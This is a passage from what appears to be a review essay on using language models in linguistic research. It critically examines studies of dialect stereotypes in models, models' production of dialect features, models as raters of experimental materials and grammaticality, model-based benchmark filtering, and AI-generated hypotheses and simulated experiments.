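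The team tested twelve versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The five words that GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5 linked most strongly with African American English included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid". In mock trials where the only evidence was one text, the models favoured conviction for 68.7 per cent of the African American English texts and 62.1 per cent of the Standard American English texts. Each of eight features had an effect by itself, including "-in" for "-ing", the variant that Campbell-Kibler's listeners interpreted differently from one another.

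Crowd workers wrote the Standard English versions of the tweets, perhaps more neatly than they would write their own messages. This could favour Standard English, but a second set of 2,000 tweets, unmatched in content, gave similar results. Tests with noisy text and other dialects, such as Appalachian English, suggested that neither errors nor dialect in general could explain the associations.

When Hofmann and colleagues replaced the tweets with the words "Black" and "White", the associations became much more positive. Training on human preferences seems to have widened this gap. They scored the favourability of each model's top five words from −2 to 2 and compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which had this training. The score for the label "Black" rose from 0.22 to 1.05, but the score for African American English barely changed, from −1.15 to −1.03. This result matters even without a human comparison,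 because a company that tested its model only by naming groups would have missed the negative associations with the dialect.

*Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) later reports that models also reproduce racial stereotypes when labeling texts. In its dialect experiment, 19 models answered yes-or-no questions about 35 pairs of texts, with each pair expressing the same content in the two varieties. The experiment collected 144,402 responses, but its main test uses the text pair as the unit of analysis, so repeated runs are not counted as independent evidence.

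### A human benchmark from 1933

Hofmann and colleagues also claim that the models' stereotypes about speakers of African American English are more negative than any human stereotypes about African Americans that experimenters have recorded. The human data come from the Princeton Trilogy, a series of studies that began in 1933, and from a 2012 follow-up. Participants received a list of adjectives and chose the five that best described a named ethnic group.

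To measure agreement, the team checked how highly each model ranked the five adjectives that participants had chosen most often. Agreement was strongest with the 1933 choices and fell almost to chance for 2012. To measure favourability, they averaged crowd ratings of the adjectives (such as −1.81 for "cruel" and 1.86 for "brilliant") over each top five, giving more weight to the stronger associations.

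The paper's most striking comparison is between models' reactions to a dialect and people's opinions about a race. The participants in those studies judged the name of a group, while the models judged tweets by unnamed writers. The condition that named race is the closest match to the human task, and in it the models' words were more positive than people's in any year.

It also compares a difference score with something more like a raw rating. In the human studies, an adjective ranked highly if many participants chose it for African Americans, whatever they chose for white Americans. In the models, it ranked highly if it was more probable after African American English than after Standard English. For example, a reader might give "friendly" a probability of 0.30 for one writer and 0.32 for the other, and "lazy" 0.02 and 0.01. "Friendly" is much more likely to describe the first writer, but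 "lazy" ranks higher by the ratio. This difference in scoring makes "more negative than any human stereotypes" hard to interpret, but it can't explain the whole result, because the condition that named race used the same kind of ratio and produced positive words.

Hofmann and colleagues cite some of the better human evidence. In one experiment, listeners judged a Black speaker giving an alibi to be more criminal, less educated and less trustworthy in African American English than in Standard English. This supports the direction of the models' associations, but it gives no reason to think that today's listeners share the views of students in 1933. A model could have picked up those views from old text or from online parodies of Black speech.

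### Naming the dialect

Two studies found that naming a dialect often increases the bias, although it should reduce the bias if later training has taught models to be careful with labels.

*Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (Bui, Holtermann and colleagues, 2025) compared two writers at a time, one using standard German and the other using one of seven dialects. The prompt contained either matching Wikipedia passages or just a description, such as "writes in Alemannic German dialect". Ten models did a version of the word test used for Straattaal and made decisions, such as which writer to send to a job stall for psychiatrists and which to one for farmworkers. In both tasks they linked dialect with being uneducated, careless and rural. In 70 per cent of comparisons on the word test and 88 per cent on the decisions, naming the dialect produced more bias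 than showing it. Randomly garbled standard German produced less bias than real dialect on every trait except friendliness, so the models weren't just reacting to odd-looking text.

Kondapally and colleagues separated the effect of the label from the effect of showing two texts together. Three models rated each tweet in the 2,019 pairs used by Hofmann and colleagues from 1 to 5 on twelve traits. The researchers measured bias with Cohen's *d*, here the average difference in ratings within a pair divided by the standard deviation of those differences. When the models saw one tweet at a time, *d* ranged from below 0.2 for determination to between 0.59 and 0.69 for articulation. When the two tweets in a pair were shown side by side, DeepSeek-V3's values were 52 per cent larger on average.

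Adding the dialect's name increased the differences further for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini when the tweets were shown side by side, but it made DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 less biased when tweets were shown singly. The abstract's statement that labels make the bias worse is too general. Bui and colleagues never showed the models a writer alone, so we can't tell from their results whether naming a German dialect would have the same effect without the comparison.

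Both papers present this as contrary to earlier work, including that of Hofmann and colleagues. The results are easier to reconcile than the papers suggest, because Hofmann's team named a race and the later studies named a dialect. Developers work hard to stop models from insulting Black people but may have done little to stop them from calling a dialect unsophisticated. Bui and colleagues also remark that safety work overlooks dialect.

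Another difference is that Kondapally and colleagues asked about the content of the tweet, while matched-guise probing asks about the person. Three of the largest effects were for articulation, incoherence and lack of sophistication, and a model might call a tweet incoherent because it has trouble processing the grammar. That isn't quite a stereotype about speakers, though it is still a problem for anyone whose writing a model assesses.

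A sociolinguist would get two opposite predictions from the German results on friendliness. Surveys have found that people consider Bavarian and Saxon friendlier than standard German. On the word test, however, 9 of 14 significant results linked dialect with unfriendliness. On the decisions, the same models linked dialect with friendliness, as the surveys did, but one decision was which writer should welcome a "chatty" new colleague and which a "distant" one, and chatty doesn't mean friendly. The seven dialects tested also did not include Saxon. The models treated all seven much alike, and evidence about Bavarian can't show whether people do too.

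### Dialect texts that a model wrote

Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, extended matched-guise probing beyond North America. They used 260 sentences, each in Standard American English, African American English, Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin, and measured the probabilities that ten open models assigned to adjectives describing a tenant, a neighbour or a roommate. The two Nigerian varieties are a useful contrast because they share a national identity but differ greatly in prestige. Negative adjectives were more probable for African American English and Nigerian Pidgin than for Standard American English, and less probable for Nigerian Standard English.

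However, a model wrote the Nigerian sentences. Two native speakers checked them for meaning and authenticity, but Abdullah and Orji acknowledge that the sentences reflect what the model has learned about the varieties. If that model exaggerated Pidgin, the ten models may have responded to the exaggeration.

The good result for Nigerian Standard English could have a similar cause. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text, averaged 46 for these sentences and 71 for the Standard American ones, which people had written. Abdullah and Orji attribute the low figure to formal, near-standard spelling. But models also tend to predict model-written prose well, so some of the apparent advantage of this educated Nigerian variety may come from the sentences being machine-written. Abdullah and Orji recommend a comparison with sentences by Nigerian writers, which would help to settle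 this.

The effects were also small. As a baseline, the team replaced the dialect texts with trivial differences, such as liking red or liking blue, and the shifts for dialect were only 1.03 to 1.51 times as large as the baseline shifts. Abdullah and Orji base their argument on which adjectives shifted, such as "corrupt" and "foreign" for Pidgin. This is reasonable, but for roommates Pidgin raised both "loud" (by 0.35) and "quiet" (by 0.33), which do not fit together in a coherent impression of a person.

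They also report a correlation of 0.923 between a variety's perplexity and its negative associations. Recalculating the correlation from the published averages gives the same figure, but from only four points, one for each variety. If the two measures were unrelated, four points would still give a correlation at least this strong about 8 per cent of the time.

Checks by native speakers may not catch every problem with model-written dialect. In *My LLM might Mimic AAE* (2025), annotators tended to disagree that real tweets in African American English sounded like something a Black American would say, but agreed that a model's continuations of such tweets did. A text can match readers' expectations of a dialect better than real examples do, and a speaker evaluation built from such texts would measure reactions to the stereotype.

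*Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026) relies even more heavily on model-written guises. Two models rewrote consumer complaints in 36 ways, for every combination of two ages, three kinds of place, two levels of education and three of social status. The researchers explored 2,000 complaints, settled on an analysis, and then ran it once on 1,000 new ones. This is a sound way to confirm a claim about how models handle complaints, but it doesn't test whether the guises resemble real people's writing. The version for an older, rural writer with a high school education, for example, reflects a model's idea of how such a person writes.

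### What models write when asked for variation

A model can associate a variant with the people who use it without being able to use it as they do. Sociolinguists usually study use by recording interviews and counting how often each variant appears, and in what circumstances. Duncan (2024), in *Does ChatGPT have sociolinguistic competence?*, had ChatGPT generate such interviews and counted the variants of seven grammatical features. For features where prescriptive grammar treats one variant as an error, ChatGPT produced almost no variation.

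The exception was the optional "that" in sentences like "She said (that) she was tired". ChatGPT left it out about as often as people do, and its omissions followed the linguistic context but did not properly follow social factors. Duncan attributes the results to the training text and to training on human feedback. The overall rate would have misled a sociolinguist, who is usually studying the social pattern.

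Dunlap and McCoy (2026), in *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models*, made a similar comparison of seven features in three models, using 272 real interviews and a large set of tweets. The models mostly underused the features. Llama 3, for example, used habitual "be" only 14 per cent as often as people did. But two models overused "ain't". They used it in 254 and 159 of every 10,000 sentences, compared with 85 in the interviews. The third model used it in fewer than one sentence per 10,000.

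Part of the gap may come from the prompts. For the interviews, Dunlap and McCoy asked each model to speak as an African American man or woman from a particular city, without asking for the dialect, and many African Americans would use little of it with an interviewer. The invented life stories also often featured absent fathers, poverty and violence, with basketball or the army as a way out. A researcher who used them as dialect samples in a speaker evaluation would also be measuring reactions to the story, much as Campbell-Kibler's listeners called Ivan lazy because of what he was talking about.

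Somewhat newer models have the same tendency. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) gave six open models the start of a tweet in African American English and compared how well they predicted two endings, such as "Imma stay in my room" and "I'm going to stay in my room". All six predicted the Standard endings better. Phi-4 did respond to the dialect, though not enough to prefer it. In a held-out test where the models had to choose between endings, it picked the Standard one 89 per cent of the time after a Standard opening and 61 per cent after one in African American English. The paper's conclusion that models fail to adapt to the dialect is therefore too strong.

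Google's Gemini had written the Standard endings, so the models may again have chosen them partly because they were machine-written. Gemma 3 seemed to be an exception in the main test, where it chose the dialect ending after a dialect opening 63 per cent of the time, but it did so 43 per cent of the time on the held-out tweets. These production studies used models from 2025 or earlier, so it is still unclear whether the strongest current models reproduce social patterns better.

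### Testing one of these findings on people

The finding about labels is worth testing with human participants because people might well react differently from models. If they react as the models did in Kondapally and colleagues' study, naming the dialect will widen the gap between ratings when both versions of a tweet appear together, and perhaps narrow it when raters see one version at a time. But people who see the words "African American English" may suspect a test of prejudice and rate the two versions more similarly in both cases.

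The experiment would need four groups of participants, who would see either single tweets or pairs, with or without the label. The group that saw single, unlabelled tweets would do a matched guise test, and the group that saw labelled pairs would do an open guise test. Participants who saw single tweets would see half the tweets in each version, and researchers would swap the versions between participants so that content could not explain the gap. Everyone would rate the writer, not the tweet, for sophistication and friendliness. Models would then do the same task with the same wording.

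The experiment tests whether the label changes the gap by a different amount for pairs than for single tweets. Comparing two such changes requires about 32σ²/δ² participants in each group, twice as many as the earlier rule for comparing two groups. If participants' average gaps have a standard deviation of 20 points and the label's effect differs by 8 points between pairs and single tweets, each group needs 200 people, or 800 in all. Two more groups could see the writer's race instead of the dialect's name, to test whether the difference between Hofmann's results and the later ones also appears in people. Black and white raters may disagree, as may people who do and don't use the dialect, so the sample should include enough of each to analyse them separately.

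Nobody appears to have published a human version of matched-guise probing with the same texts and questions. The closest case is the Dutch word test that Oldenhof and colleagues gave to forty people. The label that raised the models' scores did not affect the participants' scores.

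## Models as raters and stand-ins in linguistic experiments

Before a speaker evaluation, researchers have to check that the content of the texts won't sway the ratings. Psycholinguists, who study how people process language, also have to check their sentences, and several teams have tested whether a model can do this. Others have re-run whole experiments with a model in place of the participants. Nearly all of these studies have human answers to the same items, unlike most of the dialect studies.

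### Rejecting odd sentences and matching good ones

Psycholinguists test whether two nouns for people are harder to keep apart than a noun for a person and a noun for a thing. They compare how quickly people read "The photographer that the manager sent was helpful" and "The contract that the manager sent was helpful." The comparison is only fair if managers are about as likely to send photographers as contracts, so researchers first ask people to rate how plausible such sentences are.

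Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2024), in *Large Language Models for Psycholinguistic Plausibility Pretesting*, collected twenty ratings per sentence from each of several models for four sets of sentences that people had also rated. When the prompt included rated examples of similar sentences, GPT-4's average ratings correlated with people's at 0.78 to 0.92. Ratings from two halves of the human raters correlated at 0.87 to 0.94, so there was often little room for improvement. The model ratings cost about two cents per sentence.

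GPT-4 was good at spotting implausible sentences such as "The cleaner ate the book". When the aim was to keep only plausible sentences, it did well on two sets. On a third, a cut-off strict enough to make 80 to 90 per cent of the accepted sentences plausible kept only about half of the plausible ones. If that set had 100 plausible sentences and the cut-off kept 50 of them, with 85 per cent of the accepted sentences being plausible, it would also accept about nine that people find implausible. A more lenient cut-off keeps more plausible sentences but also accepts more implausible ones, and a researcher needs some human ratings to know where to set it.

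Matching two sentences for plausibility went much worse. Experimenters usually keep a pair if a statistical test finds no significant difference between people's ratings of the two sentences. Amouyal and colleagues looked for a cut-off on GPT-3.5's ratings that would keep the same pairs out of forty, but found none. At most cut-offs, more than half of the pairs that passed on the model's ratings would have failed on people's. The model's raw ratings correlated with people's at 0.79, but the differences within pairs correlated at only 0.31, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 0 to 0.57. The spelling experiment found a similar gap, though newer models may narrow it.

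The models' ratings also varied far less than people's, even at a temperature of 1.5. Amouyal and colleagues suggest that each model rating may resemble an average of *N* people's ratings, because the training text comes from many writers. Such an average has a variance of σ²/*N*, so if people's ratings had a standard deviation of 1.5 and the model's had 0.5, *N* would be 9. Twenty runs would then be equivalent to ratings from 180 people, and their average should predict the differences within pairs very well. The correlation of 0.31 suggests that the narrow spread has some other cause.

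### Nouns that suggest a man or a woman

Sociolinguists often need to know whether a noun makes people think of a man or a woman. The German "die Flugbegleitung" (flight attendant) usually suggests a woman, so a text that uses it isn't gender-neutral material. In *Using LLMs for experimental stimulus pretests in linguistics*, Lang, Kretzschmar and Hansen (2025) had 132 people and three models label 116 German nouns as suggesting a man, a woman or neither, and rate how strong the association was. Each noun received 33 labels from people and 33 from each model.

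GPT-4o's majority labels were similar to people's overall. It labelled 31 nouns as male, 16 as female and 69 as neither, compared with 39, 11 and 65 for people, who were tied on one noun. The smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, was useless as a stand-in for human raters because it labelled 111 of the 116 nouns as male.

A majority label can hide a lot of disagreement. Lang and colleagues measured agreement on each noun as the share of all possible pairs of answers that match:

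*P* = Σⱼ *n*ⱼ(*n*ⱼ − 1) / (*n*(*n* − 1)),

where *n*ⱼ is the number of people who chose label *j* and *n* is the total. For "Scheusal" (beast), 14 people chose "male", 14 chose "neither" and the other 5 chose "female", which gives 0.36. People agreed perfectly on only two nouns, "Gangster" and "Lebewesen" (living being), but each model gave the same label all 33 times for most nouns. A researcher who wanted neutral nouns could therefore end up with one that nearly half of the participants think of as male.

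The temperature setting explains part of this. Lang and colleagues set it to 0, so near-ties between labels would rarely show in the answers. A researcher can see them by looking at the probabilities of the possible answers, as Mangiaterra and colleagues did in their metaphor study. For the metaphor "Evolution is a lottery", GPT-3.5's most likely familiarity ratings were 2, 3 and 1, with probabilities of 0.768, 0.195 and 0.037. The weighted average is 2.158, which is more informative than 2 alone. But nobody has shown that these probabilities reveal which nouns people disagree about.

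### Predicting how people read

Ratings of materials can also serve as control variables when analyzing an experiment, for which they need to predict what people do. Mangiaterra and colleagues collected GPT ratings for 687 Italian and English metaphors, then tested whether the ratings could replace human ones in three earlier studies of how people process metaphors.

In one of these studies, people decided as fast as they could whether each of 64 metaphors made sense. They responded faster to familiar metaphors, and GPT-4o's familiarity ratings predicted response times almost as well as human ratings did. The Akaike information criterion, a measure of fit on which lower is better, was 1,331 with GPT-4o's ratings and 1,329 with people's. The smaller GPT-4o-mini did clearly worse, at 1,347, and its ratings had no significant effect when the researchers collected them through the ChatGPT website,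 where they could not set the temperature.

The results for brain activity were more mixed. The N400 is an electrical response about 400 milliseconds after a word, and it tends to be weaker for familiar metaphors. In the second study, GPT-4o's familiarity ratings predicted it at the centre and back of the head, though the estimated effect was only 60 per cent of the one for human ratings. At the front of the head, only the human ratings predicted it. Human ratings of how easily a metaphor brings a picture to mind also predicted the response, but no model's ratings did. (In the third study, neither human nor model familiarity had an effect.)

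The models agreed least with people on metaphors that people found very familiar or easy to picture. People treat a familiar metaphor as an ordinary expression, while the models tended to rate it as less familiar than people did. GPT-4o also agreed less with people on physical metaphors such as "Some singers are nightingales" (0.60) than on psychological ones such as "Parents are shields" (0.77), but with 62 metaphors of each kind, this difference could be due to chance.

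The models' comprehensibility ratings correlated with people's at more than 0.96 for the English statements that were either literal or nonsensical, compared with 0.69 to 0.79 for the metaphors. Much of this difference is probably because both models and people can tell sense from nonsense. Mangiaterra and colleagues conclude that larger GPT models can validly replace or augment human raters of metaphors. That conclusion is reasonable for familiarity ratings used as a control variable, but too strong for imageability ratings, on which GPT-4o and people correlated at only 0.37 in English.

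### Re-running published experiments

In *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?*, Cai, Duan and colleagues (2023) ran twelve classic experiments on ChatGPT and the open model Vicuna. ChatGPT reproduced the human pattern in ten and Vicuna in seven. In an experiment on dialect, both models were more likely to connect "bonnet" with a hat if the user claimed to speak American English, and with a car if the user claimed to speak British English. However, a model counted as reproducing a pattern if it showed a significant difference in the right direction, and with 1,000 runs per item that difference could be small. For example, Vicuna was counted as successful when it matched 38 per cent of round-sounding invented words and 32 per cent of spiky-sounding ones with a round shape.

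Ferrazzo (2025), in *Are Large Language Models the Future Crowd Workers of Linguistics?*, re-ran two studies with GPT-4o-mini and reports that the model "outperforms human informants in all experimental conditions tested". In the first study, by Abel Cruz, 34 Spanish-English bilinguals chose between the masculine "el" and the feminine "la" before an English noun, as in "Ya estamos en __ plane" ("We are already in the plane"). Ferrazzo counts the model as outperforming people because it more often chose the article that fits the noun's Spanish translation.

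Many bilinguals use the masculine by default, so "el border" isn't a mistake, even though the Spanish word "frontera" is feminine. Cruz wanted to find out when bilinguals use this default. A model that follows the gender of the Spanish translation more often than they do is a less accurate model of bilingual speech.

Ferrazzo considers this first study a good match, and most of the broad patterns do agree, but the model reversed one of the human differences. For feminine nouns that refer to things, people chose "la" 55 per cent of the time when the Spanish word's ending marks its gender, as in "frontera", and 70 per cent of the time when it doesn't, as in "sal" (salt). The model's figures were 88 and 73 per cent. Ferrazzo writes that these endings help speakers assign gender, and that this is especially true of models, but the human difference for these nouns is in the opposite direction.

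The second study, by Lombard, Huyghe and Gygax, was designed to find out which kinds of new word people notice most easily. In it, 68 French speakers read sentences and looked for newly invented words or new uses of old ones. People found 91 per cent of them and GPT-4o-mini found 98.5 per cent. Half of the model's few errors concerned a single word, "velours" (velvet), and without that word no difference between the kinds remained in the model's results.

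GPT-4o-mini also reported new words in 23 per cent of the sentences that had none. Ferrazzo then asked it to reason step by step and added two worked examples, which cut these false alarms to 1 per cent but lowered detection to 94 per cent. Across all sentences, accuracy rose from about 91 to 96 per cent. Ferrazzo considers the lower detection rate closer to human performance, but people's false alarm rate isn't available for comparison. The procedure also lets researchers reword a prompt until the answers look as expected, which Nguyen and Rosseel avoided.

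### The dispute over grammaticality

Linguists have argued most about whether models can judge grammar. In *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023) asked three OpenAI models whether each of 80 English sentences, half of them grammatical, was grammatically correct. They asked about each sentence ten times. The models were right 57 per cent of the time, changed their answers between repetitions and answered "yes" 75 per cent of the time. One model answered "yes" 89 per cent of the time, so it was right about almost all the grammatical sentences and wrong about most of the ungrammatical ones.

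In *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024) replied that the comparison was unfair because the human participants had pressed one of two keys, whereas the models had answered freely and the researchers had to classify their answers. When Hu and colleagues gave four models the same instructions as people, the bias towards "yes" disappeared in all but one. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 then scored higher than people, but the two older models stayed near chance. A fairer prompt can therefore remove a bias without making the judgements accurate.

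Hu and colleagues also wrote a counterpart for each sentence and checked which sentence in each pair the older models gave a higher probability. The models were nearly perfect on this test, except on one complicated construction that people also get wrong. Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024), in *Reply to Hu et al*, object that this replaces a judgement of one sentence with a comparison of two. They are right that the tasks differ. The probabilities are good evidence that the models had learned the grammatical patterns, but a researcher who plans to have a model rate single sentences also needs to know how well it does that.

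Later studies found biases towards both "yes" and "no". In *Language in Vivo vs. in Silico* (2024), models still judged grammatical sentences correctly more often than ungrammatical ones, even when the analysis counted only each model's most frequent answer to a sentence. But *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that five models leaned towards "no". In English, replacing a neutral choice between A and B with a yes-or-no question increased the number of negative answers by 31 to 203 per cent. Researchers can check for both biases by reversing half of the questions, for example by asking whether a sentence sounds unnatural.

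What counts as a correct answer matters even more for sociolinguists. Dentella and colleagues classified "themselves" for a single person as ungrammatical, but one group of their participants accepted every such sentence. Another 43 per cent accepted sentences like "Gary still perhaps drives to work", which the researchers also classified as wrong. Hu and colleagues argue convincingly that these answers show real variation between speakers rather than lapses of attention. If so, GPT-4 scored higher partly because it followed textbook grammar more closely than people do.

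*A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans* (2025) gives an example of this strictness. GPT-4o rated "The price of the tables are on the table" 2 out of 7, and its output gave the reason that the verb should agree with "price". The rule is correct for standard English, but a model that applies it to every dialect would also reject "we was", which is grammatical in many of them.

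### The same judgement for different reasons

A model can also agree with people while relying on different considerations. People accept "Lions have manes" but reject "Lions are male", although more lions are male than have manes. Linguists call such statements about a whole kind generics. Ryu and colleagues found that people's acceptance *A*, from −3 to 3, depends on how common the property is (*P*, from 0 to 100) and how strongly it points to that kind (*C*, from −3 to 3):

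*A* = −1.81 + 0.04*P* + 1.16*C* − 0.01*PC*.

Raising *P* from 10 to 90 increases acceptance by 4 points if *C* is −1, but by only 1.6 if *C* is 2. This is why people accept "Mosquitoes carry malaria", although few mosquitoes do.

Abassy, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?*, tested twelve models on Ryu's statements and on a larger set from natural text. The models combined the two factors roughly as people do, but less clearly. For Ryu's statements about properties, the two factors explained 55 per cent of the variation in people's ratings and 3 to 42 per cent of the variation in a model's ratings, depending on the model. Some of that gap is noise, because each model gave a single whole number, while the human ratings were averages.

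The best predictor of a model's acceptance of a statement was its own rating of the statement's factual accuracy. Abassy and colleagues conclude that truth matters most in models' judgments, but they had no human ratings of accuracy for these statements, so truth might be the best predictor for people too.

If models do rely more on truth, this would affect research on stereotypes, which people can hold without factual support. A model that judged "People who say 'workin' are lazy" by its accuracy would underestimate how many listeners make the connection. Abassy and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to statements about social groups, so someone would have to test this with listeners.

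### When a model vets the items

Linguists test models' grammar with thousands of minimal pairs, each labeled to show which sentence is supposed to be acceptable. People normally check these labels. In *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (November 2026), Tang and Qu examined what happens if models check them instead. They used 348 English pairs, each judged by about twenty people, and 1,693 Quebec French pairs, each judged by twelve native speakers. The models checking the labels were recent ones from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI.

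When the models chose the better sentence in each English pair, they agreed with the human majority 94 to 95 per cent of the time, slightly more often than a panel of five people did. However, a checker that approved every label would have been right about 95 per cent of the time, because at least half of the judges had rejected the label for only 19 of the 348 pairs. The models caught only 9 to 20 per cent of the doubtful labels, while a single human judge caught 47 per cent.

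Models caught more doubtful labels when they rated each sentence separately, but they also flagged many good pairs. In Quebec French, the filter that Tang and Qu had chosen in advance for their main test flagged 426 pairs, but native speakers supported the labels of 341 of them (80%). Deleting every flagged pair would remove those 341 good pairs and still leave 27 of the 112 doubtful ones.

Among the pairs that people supported, ten other models, all open, scored 18.9 percentage points lower on those the filter had flagged than on the rest. Deleting the flagged pairs raised the models' scores by 5.6 points, while deleting the same number at random made no difference.

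This is a selection effect. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 good pairs right, and a filter removes ten pairs, only four of which the model got right. The model's score rises to 76 out of 90, or 84 per cent, though its grammatical ability has not changed. Tang and Qu suggest that the checkers and the tested models are trained on similar text and so rate the same sentences as unnatural, but they did not test this explanation.

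Human checkers produce some of the same effect, because pairs that a person rejects also tend to be hard for models. In English, and in a later replication with Dutch pairs, filtering by people and by a model gave nearly identical scores. The model's filter raised scores more than the human one only in Quebec French, where the difference was 3.4 points. That may be because Quebec French is a regional variety, or just because this set had by far the most pairs.

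### What this means for dialect materials

Tang and Qu did not study dialect materials as such, and their examples don't all suggest a preference for standard language. In one pair, eleven of the twelve Quebec judges chose "copinages" (cronyism) over the English loanword "plugs" as better written, but six of the seven model checks flagged the pair. In another, the judges split evenly between a singular and a plural verb after "la majorité des amis de Pierre" ("most of Pierre's friends"). None of the checks flagged that pair, although a sociolinguist might want to study that kind of variation.

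We can still infer the risk for dialect materials from other evidence. Suppose a researcher collects 200 authentic messages in African American English and has a model remove any that sound unnatural. Models tend to underuse the grammar of this variety and assign higher probability to Standard endings, so they may well discard messages with forms such as habitual "be". The remaining messages would be closer to Standard English, or would contain mostly well-known features like "ain't".

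Participants would then rate a milder or more stereotyped version of the dialect. If the researcher compared their ratings with a model's, the agreement could be higher than it would have been on the full set of messages. The researcher can't detect this problem from the human experiment, because participants never see the discarded messages.

The risk is probably greater for varieties with little written text. *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy* (Pantelidou, Leivada and colleagues, 2025) reports a test in which six models and 160 people formed the plurals of invented words. The models were about as accurate as people overall, but did better in English and Spanish than in Catalan and Greek. Four languages are too few to establish the title's claim. By the researchers' rankings, community size and grammatical complexity both predict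 that accuracy will be highest in English and second highest in Spanish, and they differ only on the order of Catalan and Greek. But whichever explanation is right, researchers have less reason to trust a model in a smaller language, and many dialects have far less written text than Catalan.

A researcher can test a filter by mixing fifty flagged messages with fifty that passed and showing them to speakers of the dialect, without saying which are which. If the speakers accept both groups equally often, the filter has been discarding authentic language.

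### Choosing who checks the materials

A model is a reasonable choice for finding absurd sentences, as long as a person checks the ones it rejects. It can also do rough sorting where a few mistakes matter little. Lang and colleagues used the models' labels to spread male, female and neutral nouns evenly over four questionnaires, so a wrong label would only have made one questionnaire slightly unbalanced. In a well-documented language, a large model's familiarity ratings can probably serve as a control variable, once the researcher has compared a sample of them with human ratings.

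Researchers still need human raters to confirm that two texts are equally formal or plausible, or to find items that divide opinion. To judge whether a text is authentic dialect, raters must use that dialect themselves, and ideally be of the age and region in question, because outsiders may share the model's stereotypes. A few raters can be enough. In Tang and Qu's English and French data, three judges per pair balanced catching doubtful labels and keeping good ones better than any of the model checks did. Even in a small community, a researcher can usually leave three people out of the main experiment to act as raters.

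## Models as a source of hypotheses and a trial run for study designs

Researchers can find a hypothesis by asking a model for one, running an experiment on simulated participants, or training a model on chosen text and studying what it has generalised. They can also use a model to look for faults in a study before they recruit anyone.

### Asking for ideas

In *Machine-Assisted Social Psychology Hypothesis Generation* (Banker, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2024), social psychologists rated hypotheses without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. In the first study, hypotheses from a version of GPT-3 trained further on more than 100,000 abstracts received about the same ratings as those from published researchers. In the second, 56 experts rated GPT-4's hypotheses higher than the human ones on all five qualities. The gap on a five-point scale was 1.27 points for clarity, but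 only 0.31 for plausibility and 0.19 for originality.

The design of the comparison favoured GPT-4 because it was prompted to write precise hypotheses that included a comparison group, whereas the human hypotheses were sentences taken from abstracts without their context. This may be why the gap was widest for clarity.

Even a fair rating by experts would not test whether a hypothesis is true. Experts can judge whether it is clear, new and believable, but they judge believability by what they already think. Many would probably have accepted GPT-5's prediction that typos make a writer seem about as young as spellings like "gr8" do, but the human participants' ratings contradicted it.

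Ratings of an idea can also change considerably once someone carries it out. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, randomly assigned 43 researchers in language technology an idea from either an expert or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each researcher spent about 100 hours on the project, and other researchers reviewed the results without knowing where the ideas came from. The average overall score for the model's ideas fell from 5.4 out of 10 before the projects to 3.4 afterwards, while the score for the experts' ideas fell from 4.6 to 4.0.

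With so few projects, the final gap could be due to chance, but the scores for the model's ideas fell significantly more than those for the experts' ideas. Scores before and after were also only weakly correlated in most cases. These were ideas for technical methods, and newer models may do better, but the result is still a reason not to choose among a model's suggestions by how good they sound.

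Wehr, Rideaux and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the empirical loop*, tested an AI system's hypotheses on people. Their AI agents planned three psychology studies around tasks that the researchers supplied, analysed data from an online experiment that recruited 288 people, and wrote the manuscripts. The studies looked for links between visual memory, mental rotation and the vividness of mental images. All three found no relationship or a negligible one.

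This doesn't show that the system chose badly, since there were no human hypotheses to compare with its own. The third study also had usable data from only 277 participants, when the system had calculated that it needed 566. Some of the researchers work for the company that built the system. Developing each idea cost about $7 in computing, while the participants cost about $4,500. A lab that can afford only one experiment therefore gains little from a hundred cheap hypotheses unless it can tell which are worth testing.

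Some systems try to solve this by testing hypotheses on existing data. *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (2026) pairs an agent that proposes hypotheses, including some about language and style, with another that tests them statistically. The first agent then uses the results to add qualifiers or narrow its definitions. This is reasonable for exploration, but a researcher needs new data to confirm the final hypothesis.

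### Running the experiment on the model

*Automated Social Science* (Manning, Zhu and Horton, 2024) presents a system that uses GPT-4 to propose hypotheses and simulate experiments that test them. Given a scenario such as two people bargaining over a mug, the system chooses an outcome (whether they make a deal) and possible causes, such as the buyer's budget and the seller's attachment to the mug. It then creates simulated people who differ in these respects, has them talk, asks them what happened, and fits a linear equation to the answers, in which each coefficient estimates the effect of one cause.

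In the simulations, a seller's attachment made a deal less likely, and a remorseful defendant got lower bail. The number of cases the judge had already heard that day did not affect the bail amount. Manning and colleagues acknowledge that none of the findings is counterintuitive.

They also described the experiments to GPT-4 and asked it to predict the coefficients. It usually got the direction right, but its predictions were on average 13.2 times as large as the simulated effects. Asking a model to predict the results of an experiment is therefore a poor substitute for simulating the experiment with the model.

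Neither answer shows how large the effect is in people, because no human participants took part. The best outside support comes from a simulated auction, where the final price was close to the second-highest amount any bidder would pay, as auction theory predicts. The simulation was also much more accurate than asking GPT-4 for the prices directly. But agreement with a well-known theory is weak evidence that simulations are accurate where no theory exists.

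Another weakness of the bargaining simulation is that its prompts tell the seller how attached to be to the mug, so the effect may partly reflect a model acting out an instruction. A simulated speaker evaluation largely avoids this, because the researcher varies the text and doesn't tell the model how to react. It can still get the size of an effect wrong, as when DeepSeek's drop in formality was only half as large as people's. A simulation is therefore more useful for suggesting the direction of an effect than for deciding how many participants to recruit.

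### Studying what a model has generalised

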